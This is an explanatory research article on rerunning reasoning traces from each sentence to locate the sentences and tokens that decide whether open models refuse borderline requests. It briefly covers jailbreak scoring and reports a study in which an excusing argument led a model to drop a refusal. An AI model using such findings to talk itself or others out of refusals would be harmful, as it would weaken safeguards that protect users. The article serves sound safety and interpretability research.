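# Resampling Reasoning Traces to Find the Sentences That Decide Refusal

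## How a reasoning model comes to refuse, and how a trace is rerun from the middle

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train most such models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. Many current models are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before answering. For a borderline request, the trace often contains remarks both for and against helping. Researchers cut the trace somewhere in the middle, have the model write the rest again many times, and count how often it refuses. Repeating this after each sentence shows where in the trace the refusal rate changes. These experiments test whether a refusal depends on a few identifiable sentences, and whether the same sentences recur with new samples, other prompts and other models.

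### From prompt to answer

At every step the model computes a number *z* for each token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. A sampler then draws one token at random, the token joins the text, and the next step starts from the lengthened text. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how far the draw favors the likeliest tokens:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

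At temperature *T* = 1, the sampler uses the model's own probabilities. At *T* = 0.6, a common choice for reasoning models, a 60–40 split between two tokens becomes roughly 66–34. As *T* approaches zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, so every run from the same text is identical. Rerunning a trace needs a temperature above zero because the method depends on differences between runs.

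The prompt, trace and final answer always come in that order, separated by special markers. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 models write the trace inside a thinking block. GPT-OSS-20B writes it in a channel named "analysis" and the answer in one named "final", as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains. The same token-by-token process produces the trace and the answer, and each token of the answer depends on the whole trace.

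Chat models without reasoning write no trace before they answer, so their first words to the user already commit them to refusing or complying. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The paper also compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their base versions gave to each token of harmful answers. These differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Even Llama-2-7B without safety training, which gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, did so for only 2.1% when the researchers wrote "I apologize, but I cannot" as its first words.

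Qi and colleagues named this pattern shallow safety alignment and traced it to the training data. Human-written example replies rarely begin to help and then refuse. A model that has learned to open with a refusal also rarely begins to help, so training has few such replies to correct. Newer methods also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training scheme that, at positions 20 to 100, suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

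A refusal can form in more places in a reasoning model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) lists the transition from prompt to trace, any point within the trace, and the transition from trace to answer. Explicit reasoning can change the outcome. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes a deliberating model that dropped a firm refusal in response to an argument excusing the request, and refused a harmless request in response to an argument incriminating it. This does not establish how often a model's own reasoning changes the outcome in ordinary use, and in some models the first sentence of the trace can be enough to determine whether the model refuses.

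The point in a trace where refusal is decided determines which text is worth using for safety training, because rewarding careful deliberation late in a trace achieves little if the outcome no longer depends on it. It also determines whether a passage about safety rules helped produce the refusal or merely came before it, which matters to anyone who reads traces to check on a model.

### Rerunning a trace

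The sentence-by-sentence procedure comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which used it to find the steps that a model's final answer to a math problem depended on. Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted it to refusal.

1. Run the model once on a prompt and keep everything it writes. The trace from this run is the base trace.
2. Split the base trace into sentences.
3. Fix a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the first *i* sentences of the base trace. Start with *i* = 0, the prompt alone.
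4. Draw *k* rollouts. In each one the model continues from the prefix, writing the remainder of the trace and a final answer anew.
5. Judge each final answer as compliance or refusal.
6. Divide the number of compliant answers by *k*. The result estimates the compliance probability at that prefix.
7. Add the next sentence of the base trace to the prefix and repeat from step 4 until the trace ends.

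The estimates, plotted along the base trace, form its outcome curve. A sentence's jump is the change in the estimate from just before that sentence to just after it.

Bogdan and colleagues argue for analyzing traces by sentence because a sentence is more coherent than a token and often coincides with one step of reasoning, while a paragraph tends to mix several steps. The method of splitting can be crude. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) splits the traces of GPT-OSS-20B at blank lines and after any period, question mark or exclamation mark followed by a space, which also separates a list item's number from its text.

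Compute limits the choice of *k*. The mathematical traces in *Thought Anchors* average 144 sentences, so at 100 rollouts per sentence a trace takes about 14,400 rollouts. Yamaguchi and colleagues drew ten per prefix. Measuring at fewer points also reduces compute. *The belief-action gap* places its prefixes about 20 tokens apart, and wider on long traces, with at most 80 for each decision. The choice of prompt matters too, because a prompt that the model always refuses gives a flat curve. For this reason, Bogdan and colleagues kept only problems their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

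Stopping the trace at the cut and making the model answer at once takes even less compute. *Thought Anchors* tried this and found a drawback. Suppose the answer needs a certain calculation, which the model reliably performs late in the trace. Forced answers will be poor at every cut before the calculation, even if an early plan had already made it almost certain, so the method will identify the calculation as the important step instead of the plan. A full rollout lets the model continue to the calculation, so the plan's effect shows up at the plan.

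A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. A user makes a borderline request in the harassment category, the model refuses after a five-sentence trace, and a researcher draws ten rollouts from each prefix.

| Prefix ends after | Compliant rollouts | Compliance probability | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| the prompt | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | – |
| sentence 1, which restates the request | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
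| sentence 2, which supposes a joke among friends | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| sentence 3, which recalls a rule on harassment | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| sentence 4, which considers a milder version | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | +0.1 |
| sentence 5, which resolves to decline | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

The outcome curve starts level at 0.6, rises to 0.8, falls to 0.2 at sentence 3, rises slightly at sentence 4, and ends at zero. Sentence 5 announces the refusal, but sentence 3 accounts for most of the shift toward it. The rise at sentence 4 amounts to one rollout in ten, which is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

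The jumps must add up to the distance between the ends of the curve, here −0.6. A trace can cover that distance in one large step or in many small ones, and nothing in the method favors either. There is a second constraint. The compliance probability at a prefix is an average over all the sentences *s* that the model might write next:

$$c(\text{prefix}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \text{prefix}) \cdot c(\text{prefix} + s)$$

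If the probability is exactly 0.8 before sentence 3 and 0.2 after it, we can limit how common such a sentence is. Sentences that lower the probability to 0.2 have a combined chance *q* of appearing at that point, and the alternatives can raise it to 1 at most. So 0.2*q* + (1 − *q*) must be at least 0.8, which means *q* is at most one quarter. A steep drop from a high level can therefore only come from a sentence that the model seldom writes there. A fall from 0.5 to zero can come from a more common sentence, since sentences with that effect could appear in up to half of all runs.

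### Scoring the answers

Step 5 needs a judge, and with thousands of rollouts the judge is usually another language model. The most common scoring rule comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around refusal training. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that earlier scorers counted a jailbreak as successful whenever the model did not openly refuse, even if the reply was incoherent. Their judge answers three questions: whether the reply refuses (1 for yes, 0 for no), how specific it is, and how convincing it is. The last two are ratings from 1 to 5, which the scorer rescales to run from 0 to 1, so that a 3 becomes 0.5. Then

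$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

A score of 0 usually means a flat refusal in a sentence or two. A reply that does not refuse but contains nothing specific or convincing also gets 0, because it is as useless to the user as a refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe a 0.5 reply as one that takes up the topic but leads with disclaimers and offers little of use. A score of 1 means the model supplies what the user asked for without resistance.

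Souly and colleagues checked the rule against human ratings of 1,361 replies on the same scale. The rule's average error was 0.077, compared with 0.580 for a simple search for refusal phrases. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) still uses the same three questions and adds an instruction that the judge must never refuse.

The judge receives the prompt and the final answer but not the trace. A refusal therefore scores 0 even when the trace is full of harmful detail, and a complete answer scores 1 however much the trace discusses safety. Outcome curves depend on this separation because a judge that could read the trace might lower the score in response to a sentence about safety rules, even if that sentence hadn't changed the answer.

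A graded score mixes willingness with ability, so a small model that tries to comply and does it badly scores in the same range as one that holds back. The mean can also be ambiguous, since a mean of 0.5 over ten rollouts may come from five refusals and five full answers, or from ten hedged replies that each score 0.5. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore also report the standard deviation, which is 0.5 in the first case and zero in the second. They chose GPT-OSS-20B as the judge because of cost, so one of the models under study also scored all the others. They compared its scores with those of the usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 200 replies and found a small difference, which they accepted.

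Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, use a yes-or-no label that is also based only on the final answer, not the trace. They give each answer to four classifiers and count it as a refusal if at least three classify it as one. Ties count as compliance.

### Four open models

Yamaguchi and colleagues worked with four models whose weights anyone can download. Three learned to reason through distillation, which trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher.

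DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B have the same teacher, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers fine-tuned existing Llama and Qwen base models on about 800,000 samples of the teacher's output, for two to three passes over the data. The teacher had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Part of its reward came from a safety model that was trained on 106,000 prompts with replies marked safe or unsafe, and that scored the teacher's trace as well as its answer. The students had no reinforcement learning, and their documentation mentions no separate safety training, so anything they learned from DeepSeek-R1 about refusing came from imitating its output.

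*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two rounds of distillation for Qwen3-8B. The model was first trained on finished outputs from larger Qwen3 models. It then generated its own outputs, and training moved its token probabilities toward those that a larger model assigned to the same text. Qwen3-8B can also run with thinking switched off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the software then inserts an empty thinking block and the model replies directly. Researchers can therefore compare the same weights with and without a trace.

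GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of the four with documented safety training of its own. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning similar to that used for its o3 model and taught it to refuse through deliberative alignment, a method described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, put the relevant safety rules in front of each prompt, and collect traces that cite the rules. They then remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the prompts and traces, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the rules.

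The two training methods can also be combined. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) passes this kind of safety reasoning from a stronger reasoning model to a weaker one. Among the four models here, training method and size vary together. The distilled models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, while GPT-OSS-20B has 20.9 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in where the models refuse therefore cannot be attributed to training alone.

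## How much of the outcome is still open when reasoning begins

Before searching a trace for decisive sentences, researchers need to know whether the trace affects the outcome. If a model decided to refuse while processing the prompt, every trace it wrote for that prompt would end the same way. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on 2,446 prompts. Most came from five published collections of harmful and borderline requests. They added 500 more borderline requests because some models, particularly GPT-OSS-20B, refused so much of the main set.

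Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five final answers per trace, giving up to 25 scored answers per prompt. The researchers computed the standard deviation of the scores in two ways. With only the prompt fixed, they computed it across all the answers to that prompt. With the trace also fixed, they computed it across the five answers that followed each trace, then averaged over the prompt's traces. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer after one scores 0 while every answer after the other scores 1. The pooled standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard deviation within each trace is zero, so the choice of trace accounts for all the variation.

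| Model | Mean score | Average standard deviation, prompt fixed | Average standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 7% |

In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome is almost entirely settled once the trace is complete. In the three distilled models it still varies at that point, though because the score is graded, some of that variation may reflect differences in how detailed a compliant answer is.

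The averages combine very different prompts. Some, especially for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, drew a refusal every time and add zero to both columns. Each model also had prompts with a standard deviation near 0.5 when pooled and almost zero within a trace. For one identity-theft request, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote five traces, and the researchers sampled ten answers after each. The answers all scored 0 after three of the traces and all scored 1 after the other two.

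A model may decide during the trace and still reach the same outcome every time, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, so a low figure with only the prompt fixed does not show that the decision came before the trace. GPT-OSS-20B's 0.045 could come from a model that considers each request afresh and nearly always refuses, or from one that never considers it. The test also does not show where in the trace a decision occurs, since all of the effect could come from the opening sentence.

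### How much of the fall is arithmetic

Five draws often agree by chance, so a standard deviation computed from five draws tends to be too low. The paper does not correct for this, and the calculation that follows is not in it. For a yes-or-no outcome with compliance probability 0.5, the true standard deviation is 0.50. Samples of 25 give 0.49 on average, and samples of five give 0.43. At a probability of 0.1 the true value is 0.30, while 25 draws give 0.28 and five give 0.17. The average would therefore fall between the two columns even if all traces were interchangeable. (These values divide by the number of draws. Dividing by one less, which some other figures in the paper imply, raises the five-draw values to 0.48 and 0.19.)

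The shortfall is worst when one outcome is rare. Suppose five traces have five answers each, and only one of the 25 answers complies. The pooled standard deviation is 0.196. Four traces have a standard deviation of zero and the fifth has 0.4, so the average within traces is 0.08, or 41% of the pooled figure. For a yes-or-no outcome, arithmetic alone does not lower the expected share below about 41% (45% when dividing by n − 1 instead of n). For GPT-OSS-20B, the share is only 7%. Its pooled standard deviation is 0.045, so if its traces made no difference, the average within traces should have been at least 0.018, but the measured value is 0.003.

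The distilled models keep between 51% and 62%, but arithmetic could produce that range, so their averages are weak evidence on their own. The results for individual prompts are much stronger evidence. If traces made no difference and the compliance probability were 0.5, all five answers after a given trace would agree one time in 16, and this would happen for all five of a prompt's traces about once in a million prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues found some such prompts in every model, out of fewer than 2,500. The trace therefore has a real effect in all four models, but the averages exaggerate its size.

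### From traces to sentences

Variances are easier to work with than standard deviations because they add up. If the compliance probability at the prompt is $p_0$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is $p_0(1-p_0)$. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason about images and text, splits this variance in a standard way. With $c_T$ for the compliance probability once a trace of *T* sentences is complete,

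$$p_0(1-p_0) = \mathrm{Var}(c_T) + \mathbb{E}[c_T(1-c_T)]$$

The first term is the variation between traces, and the second is the variation that remains once a trace is finished. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, a trace accounts for more of the variance than the table might suggest. If every trace of a prompt leaves half the true standard deviation, only a quarter of the variance remains.

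The variation between traces can be split further into contributions from single sentences. As the formula in the previous section showed, the compliance probability before a sentence is the average of the probabilities after each possible next sentence, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. Some sentences would raise the probability and others would lower it, but the expected change is zero. The compliance probability along a naturally sampled trace is therefore a martingale.

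Let $J_t$ be the jump at sentence *t*, so that $c_t = c_{t-1} + J_t$. Squaring both sides gives

$$c_t^2 = c_{t-1}^2 + 2c_{t-1}J_t + J_t^2$$

The middle term averages to zero because the expected jump is zero whatever the value of $c_{t-1}$. At each sentence the average of $c^2$ therefore grows by the average squared jump, and over the whole trace it grows from $p_0^2$ to $p_0^2 + \sum_t \mathbb{E}[J_t^2]$. The average of $c_T$ itself is still $p_0$. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

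$$p_0(1-p_0) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[J_t^2] + \mathbb{E}[c_T(1-c_T)]$$

The expected sum of squared jumps therefore equals the variance between traces. If a prompt's traces lead to different outcomes, there must be jumps somewhere along them, and the squares of those jumps have a fixed expected total. The same argument applies to a graded score between 0 and 1 if the variance of the score, which is never larger than $p_0(1-p_0)$, replaces that term.

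The result is much older than reasoning models. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use it to test whether people revise their beliefs rationally, and illustrate it with two tosses of a fair coin. An observer's belief that both will land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50% and then moves to 100% or zero, so the squared movements total 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops to zero and stays there, so the total is 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, prove the corresponding theorem for reasoning traces on problems with checkable answers. The outcome is certain by the end of those traces, so the squared jumps add up, on average, to the whole variance, which is at most one quarter.

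The no-drift property holds only if the base trace and the rollouts come from the same model at the same settings, and each rollout continues to the model's own final answer. Forcing the model to answer at the cut gives a different curve, which can drift. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show the difference on math problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model. They chose 90 points at which the model would already answer correctly if stopped, and inserted a sentence claiming that a wrong answer was correct. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was correct in 32.2% of cases. When it continued reasoning, it was correct in 93.6%, compared with 94.4% without the false claim. A curve of forced answers would therefore drop sharply and then predictably recover, while the full-rollout curve would barely move.

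### Large jumps must be few

A limited total of squares leaves room for only a few large jumps. Each jump of size *d* or more, in either direction, contributes at least *d*² to the sum. If $N_d$ is the number of such jumps in a trace, then

$$\mathbb{E}[N_d] \le \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{d^2}$$

The limit is loosest for a prompt that the model refuses half the time.

| Compliance probability at the prompt | Average number of jumps of 0.2 or more, at most | Average number of jumps of 0.5 or more, at most |
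|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 1 |
| 0.2 (or 0.8) | 4 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 (or 0.9) | 2.25 | 0.36 |

These limits apply to the average over many traces, so a single trace can exceed them. The five-sentence example in the previous section had a starting probability of 0.6, which limits the average sum to 0.24, but its squared jumps add up to 0.50. Very large sums must be uncommon, though. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when the starting probability is 0.5, the sum exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time, and their numerical work suggests a cutoff nearer to 1.31.

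A finding that only a few sentences in a trace have large jumps is therefore not specific to refusal, because it would hold for any yes-or-no outcome of any random process, including one with no decisive moments. If the probability of compliance starts at 0.5 and moves up or down by 0.1 with equal chance until it reaches 0 or 1, it takes 25 steps on average, no step matters more than another, and no jump reaches 0.2. In a trace of 144 sentences, the average length in the mathematical study by Bogdan and colleagues, equal jumps would be only about 0.04 each.

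Models can differ in how much of the variance comes from large jumps. In the five-sentence example, the sentence recalling a rule on harassment has a squared jump of 0.36, or 72% of the total. If refusals typically looked like that, a few sentences would decide them. If the largest jumps accounted for only a tenth of the total, the outcome would build up gradually, even though some sentence would still rank first. Measuring the share takes care because sampling noise also produces jumps, and squaring makes them all positive.

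### Traces chosen by their outcome

The no-drift property fails when researchers keep only the traces that end in refusal, as those who study refusal are inclined to do. For example, if a prompt has a compliance probability of 0.5 and the outcome is always certain by the end of the trace, the average change across all traces is zero. Among the refusals alone, the compliance probability always falls from 0.5 to 0, so the average change is −0.5 and the sentences seem to push steadily toward refusal.

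The size of this distortion follows from the same algebra. Among traces that will end in refusal, sentences that lower the compliance probability are overrepresented. If the current probability is *c*, the expected next jump in the selected traces is

$$\mathbb{E}[J \mid \text{refusal}] = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[J^2]}{1-c}$$

where the average on the right runs over everything the model might write next. Any prefix that leaves something for the next sentence to settle thus shows a downward drift in the selected traces, whatever the sentences are about.

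An election example from Augenblick and Rabin shows how selected cases can mislead. A politician wins only if three weeks pass without a gaffe. An observer starts with a 1/8 estimate of the politician's chance of winning. The estimate rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 as each week passes safely, or drops to zero at the first gaffe. Averaged over all possible campaigns, it stays at 1/8 throughout. Someone who looked only at winning campaigns would see it rise every week, with squared movement totaling 21/64, three times the overall average of 7/64.

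Choosing prompts by their refusal rate doesn't cause this problem, as long as researchers then draw new traces and keep all of them. For the same reason, to claim that safety sentences lower the probability of compliance, researchers need traces that ended in compliance as well as refusal.

### Whether the model has already decided

A common objection is that a sentence such as "I should decline" may only report a decision the model has already made internally, in which case finding the sentence would not show where the model made the decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer the model has determined before its chain of thought.

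Evidence for early decisions comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool. In some cases the probes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found changed the model's choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new choice.

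Ri and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on refusal itself. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the first token of the trace, whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95 across four models. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen refused case above a randomly chosen complied one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier given only the text of the first token performed close to chance.

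A probe can score this well even when no prompt's outcome is settled before reasoning begins. For example, if a model complies with half its prompts 90% of the time and with the other half 10% of the time, a probe that only recognizes which half a prompt belongs to has an AUROC of 0.90. Each prompt still has a one-in-ten chance of the less likely outcome, and any sentence that causes that outcome appears in the trace. Ri and colleagues generated one completion per prompt for this test, so their result mainly reflects differences between prompts. The variance test compares traces of the same prompt.

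They also cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight final answers from each cut. They measured disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of refusals. Eight fair coin flips would average 0.875 on this measure, and all four models were already below 0.2 at the 20% cut. This shows that little was open by then, but with no cut before 20%, the measure can't distinguish outcomes settled by the prompt from those settled by the first fifth of the trace. Ri and colleagues also treat a run with no thinking as a cut at 0%, which suggests that the model answered directly from each cut without reasoning further. If so, these forced answers can agree even when further reasoning would still change the outcome.

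Resampling answers the objection more directly. The model computes its activations from the text so far, so a rollout starts from the same internal state the model was in when it wrote the base trace. If that state already contained a final decision to refuse, nearly all rollouts from it would refuse. A sentence in which the model only restated that decision would have a jump close to zero, because the compliance probability would already be near zero before it. In the five-sentence example, eight of ten rollouts started just before the sentence about harassment rules complied, so the model cannot simply have been restating an earlier refusal in that sentence.

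Ri and colleagues used other models to label each sentence of a reasoning trace as leaning toward refusal, compliance or neither, then examined the points where the leaning reversed. In 72.8% to 76.6% of these reversals, at least 95% of the answers sampled just before the change had the same outcome, either refusal or compliance. The text of those traces suggests that the model was still deciding, but the outcome was nearly fixed.

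A compliance probability near 0.5 shows that the outcome is undecided, but a probability near 0 or 1 does not show that the model has already decided. A model that multiplies reliably has a success probability near 1 before it starts a long multiplication, yet it has not worked out the product. Similarly, a model may be certain to refuse a request only because it is certain to recall the relevant rule halfway through the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that chooses whether to act or abstain. Probes at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning predicted the choice no better than the text alone did, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. At the end of the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976. A probe can also succeed without detecting a decision, because the activations just before a word may reflect that word and not the final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a test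 to distinguish the two, which trains probes just before a model names a candidate that it will not choose.

How open the outcome is also depends on the sampling settings. At temperature zero, the probability of compliance is 0 or 1 from the start, so no sentence changes it. At the usual settings, a model may consistently tend to refuse after one kind of opening sentence and comply after another, while chance determines which opening it writes. That sentence then settles the outcome of the run, but the model may have written it without weighing anything.

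Finally, a jump measures the effect of the whole sentence, not of any one part. The first few words may shift the outcome and the rest may only state it, or an incidental phrase may have an effect that the stated reason does not. Separating these possibilities requires resampling from points within the sentence, or replacing the sentence with a different one and resampling from there.

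## Pivotal, forking and cliff tokens

Rollouts can start after any token, even mid-sentence, so resampling can also show which word of a sentence moved the outcome. Three research groups have done this, each with its own definition of a decisive token. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) searched for pivotal tokens to train Microsoft's phi-4 model on them. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens in the output of GPT-3.5. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for cliff tokens in seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters each.

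In this section, $c_t$ is the probability of the outcome of interest just after token *t*, not sentence *t*.

| Term | Condition | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal token | $\lvert c_t - c_{t-1} \rvert$ reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.2 | Up or down |
| Forking token, by position | The distribution of outcomes changes abruptly at *t* and stays changed | Any |
| Forking token, by alternative | Swapping token *t* for another probable one moves the distribution of outcomes by more than a set distance | Any |
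| Cliff token | $c_{t-1} - c_t$ exceeds 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error | Down only |

Nearly all of this work used questions with known answers, and the researchers checked whether each rollout's answer was correct. For refusal, the probability of compliance replaces the probability of success, and a judge that reads only the final answer, like the one Yamaguchi and colleagues used, replaces the answer key. Other scores can also be used. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) outlines a version with a toxicity score, for a model that gave a toxic reply when asked for a joke. The average score of the continuations is near 0 at the start of the reply and near 1 at the end, and the forking point is where it jumps.

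The substitution has two consequences. First, a judge makes mistakes that an answer key does not, and these mistakes shrink the measured jumps. If the judge mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of compliant answers, every measured jump is 10% too small. Second, a fall in compliance may be right or wrong depending on the request, whereas a fall in success is always bad. A search for the tokens that decide refusal should therefore look for rises as well as falls.

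None of the three groups measured refusal or studied a reasoning model's separate reasoning trace. GPT-3.5, the Llama and Gemma models, and Qwen3 with its thinking mode off all wrote their steps in the visible reply.

### Pivotal token search

Estimating the success probability after every token is expensive. Abdin and colleagues saved compute by repeatedly halving the response:

1. Take one complete response and estimate the success probability before its first token and after its last.
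2. If the two estimates differ by less than the threshold, discard the whole stretch.
3. Otherwise cut the stretch in half, estimate the probability at the cut, and apply step 2 to each half.
4. When a stretch is down to one token and the change across it still reaches the threshold, record that token as pivotal.

If a 256-token response has one pivotal token and the probability changes nowhere else, the search needs estimates at 10 prefixes (the two ends and eight cuts). Checking every token would take 257 estimates.

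The researchers searched only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. This agrees with the previous section's limit on large jumps. Under that limit, responses with a starting probability of 0.05 average at most about 1.2 jumps of 0.2 or more. The filter also guarantees that the search gets past its first comparison when the threshold is 0.2. The answer is fixed by the end of a response, so the final probability is 0 or 1, which is at least 0.2 away from any starting value between 0.2 and 0.8.

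The report illustrates pivotal tokens with GPT-4o's solution to a competition mathematics problem, sampled at temperature 1. The probability of success before the first token was 0.31. The researchers drew 529 rollouts after each token, which kept the standard error of each estimate to about 0.02 or less, and marked the tokens that changed the probability of success by at least 0.2. One was "negative", which made success likely. The model had assigned this token a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.66 for the most likely token, "product". A later token, "(a)", lowered the chance of success. Its probability was 0.12, compared with 0.88 for "(b)". Many other tokens in the solution were less likely than "negative" but made little difference.

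### Jumps that cancel

Halving can miss pivotal tokens because it compares only the ends of each stretch. Suppose a model refuses a request after an eight-token trace, and its probability of complying changes as follows (the numbers are made up).

| After token | start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance probability | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

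Tokens 2, 4 and 7 are pivotal at a threshold of 0.2. The search compares the values at the two ends, 0.7 and 0, and cuts after token 4. The first half starts and ends at 0.7, so the search discards it and misses tokens 2 and 4. It finds token 7 in the second half. It would have found all three if the first cut had come after token 3.

Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds every pivotal token only if the success probability moves nearly always in one direction over the response. But *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measured the same kind of curve and found that it often rises and falls strongly, partly because models go off on tangents, and that some of its sharp spikes are hard to interpret.

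Ko and colleagues estimated the success probability after every token of 1,610 responses and found 709 cliff tokens. To measure how many a coarser check would miss, they then compared only the ends of fixed blocks of text. Blocks of four tokens caught 40.7% of the cliffs, and blocks of 32 caught 34.5%. About 40% of the flagged blocks contained no cliff, because several small drops had added up to a large one. The test used fixed blocks rather than recursive halving, and some of the missed cliffs may have been chance dips in the estimates that vanished at the next token. Still, the result suggests that halving may miss refusal decisions. When a model recalls a safety rule and then reasons its way out of following it, the probability of refusal jumps up and then back down, and the search discards such pairs of opposite jumps.

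### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow and colleagues asked what would have happened if the model had written a different token. Their method has three sampling stages.

1. Have the model write one response, always taking its most likely token. This is the base path. At each position, record the probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. At each position, take every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them. Place each one after the base path up to that point and draw 30 continuations.
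3. Have a second language model extract the final answer from each continuation.

The researchers combined the answers into two kinds of distribution. The first, $o_{t,w}$, is the distribution of final answers when the token at position *t* is *w*. The second, $o_t$, averages these over the possible tokens, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one:

$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{base path before } t)\; o_{t,w}$$

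For a yes-or-no outcome, $o_t$ corresponds to $c_{t-1}$, the probability just before the token. For the token on the base path, $o_{t,w}$ corresponds to $c_t$. (The paper also weights each continuation by its own probability. Continuations drawn from the model already occur in proportion to their probability, so this gives extra influence to short and predictable ones.)

Each distribution has its own statistical test. For $o_t$, the researchers measured how far it had moved from its starting value at each position, then fitted a model that splits this curve into straight segments with sudden breaks, called change points. They accepted that a response had at least one change point if the Bayes factor, here the probability of one or more divided by the probability of none, was greater than 9, which is equivalent to a probability of more than 90%.

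Reducing each distribution to its distance from the start discards the direction of movement. If compliance started at 0.5, then rose to 0.9 and later fell to 0.1, the distance would be the same at both points, so this test could miss a complete reversal. It can also report false breaks, because the software rescaled tiny movements on nearly flat curves. The researchers had to add artificial noise to suppress these.

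The test of $o_{t,w}$ is a survival analysis, a method from research on how long patients or machines last. At each position, the hazard $h_t$ is the total probability of the alternative tokens that lead to a very different distribution from the one that follows the base path's own token, $w^*$. Survival is the chance of getting through the whole response without drawing any of them:

$$h_t = \sum_w P(w)\,\mathbf{1}\big[d(o_{t,w},\, o_{t,w^*}) > \epsilon\big], \qquad S = \prod_t (1 - h_t)$$

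The paper's printed formula for survival is one minus the product of the hazards, but its plotted curves decline gradually, which fits the standard formula given here. The main results use $\epsilon = 0.6$. With two possible outcomes, that means a shift of more than 0.42 in the probability of either one. Even a 1% hazard at each of 150 tokens reduces survival to 22%.

The researchers ran both tests on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. One response took about a million tokens of sampling.

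| Task | Responses with a change point | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of four names (LastLetter) | 63% | 0.30 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Multiple-choice algebra problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
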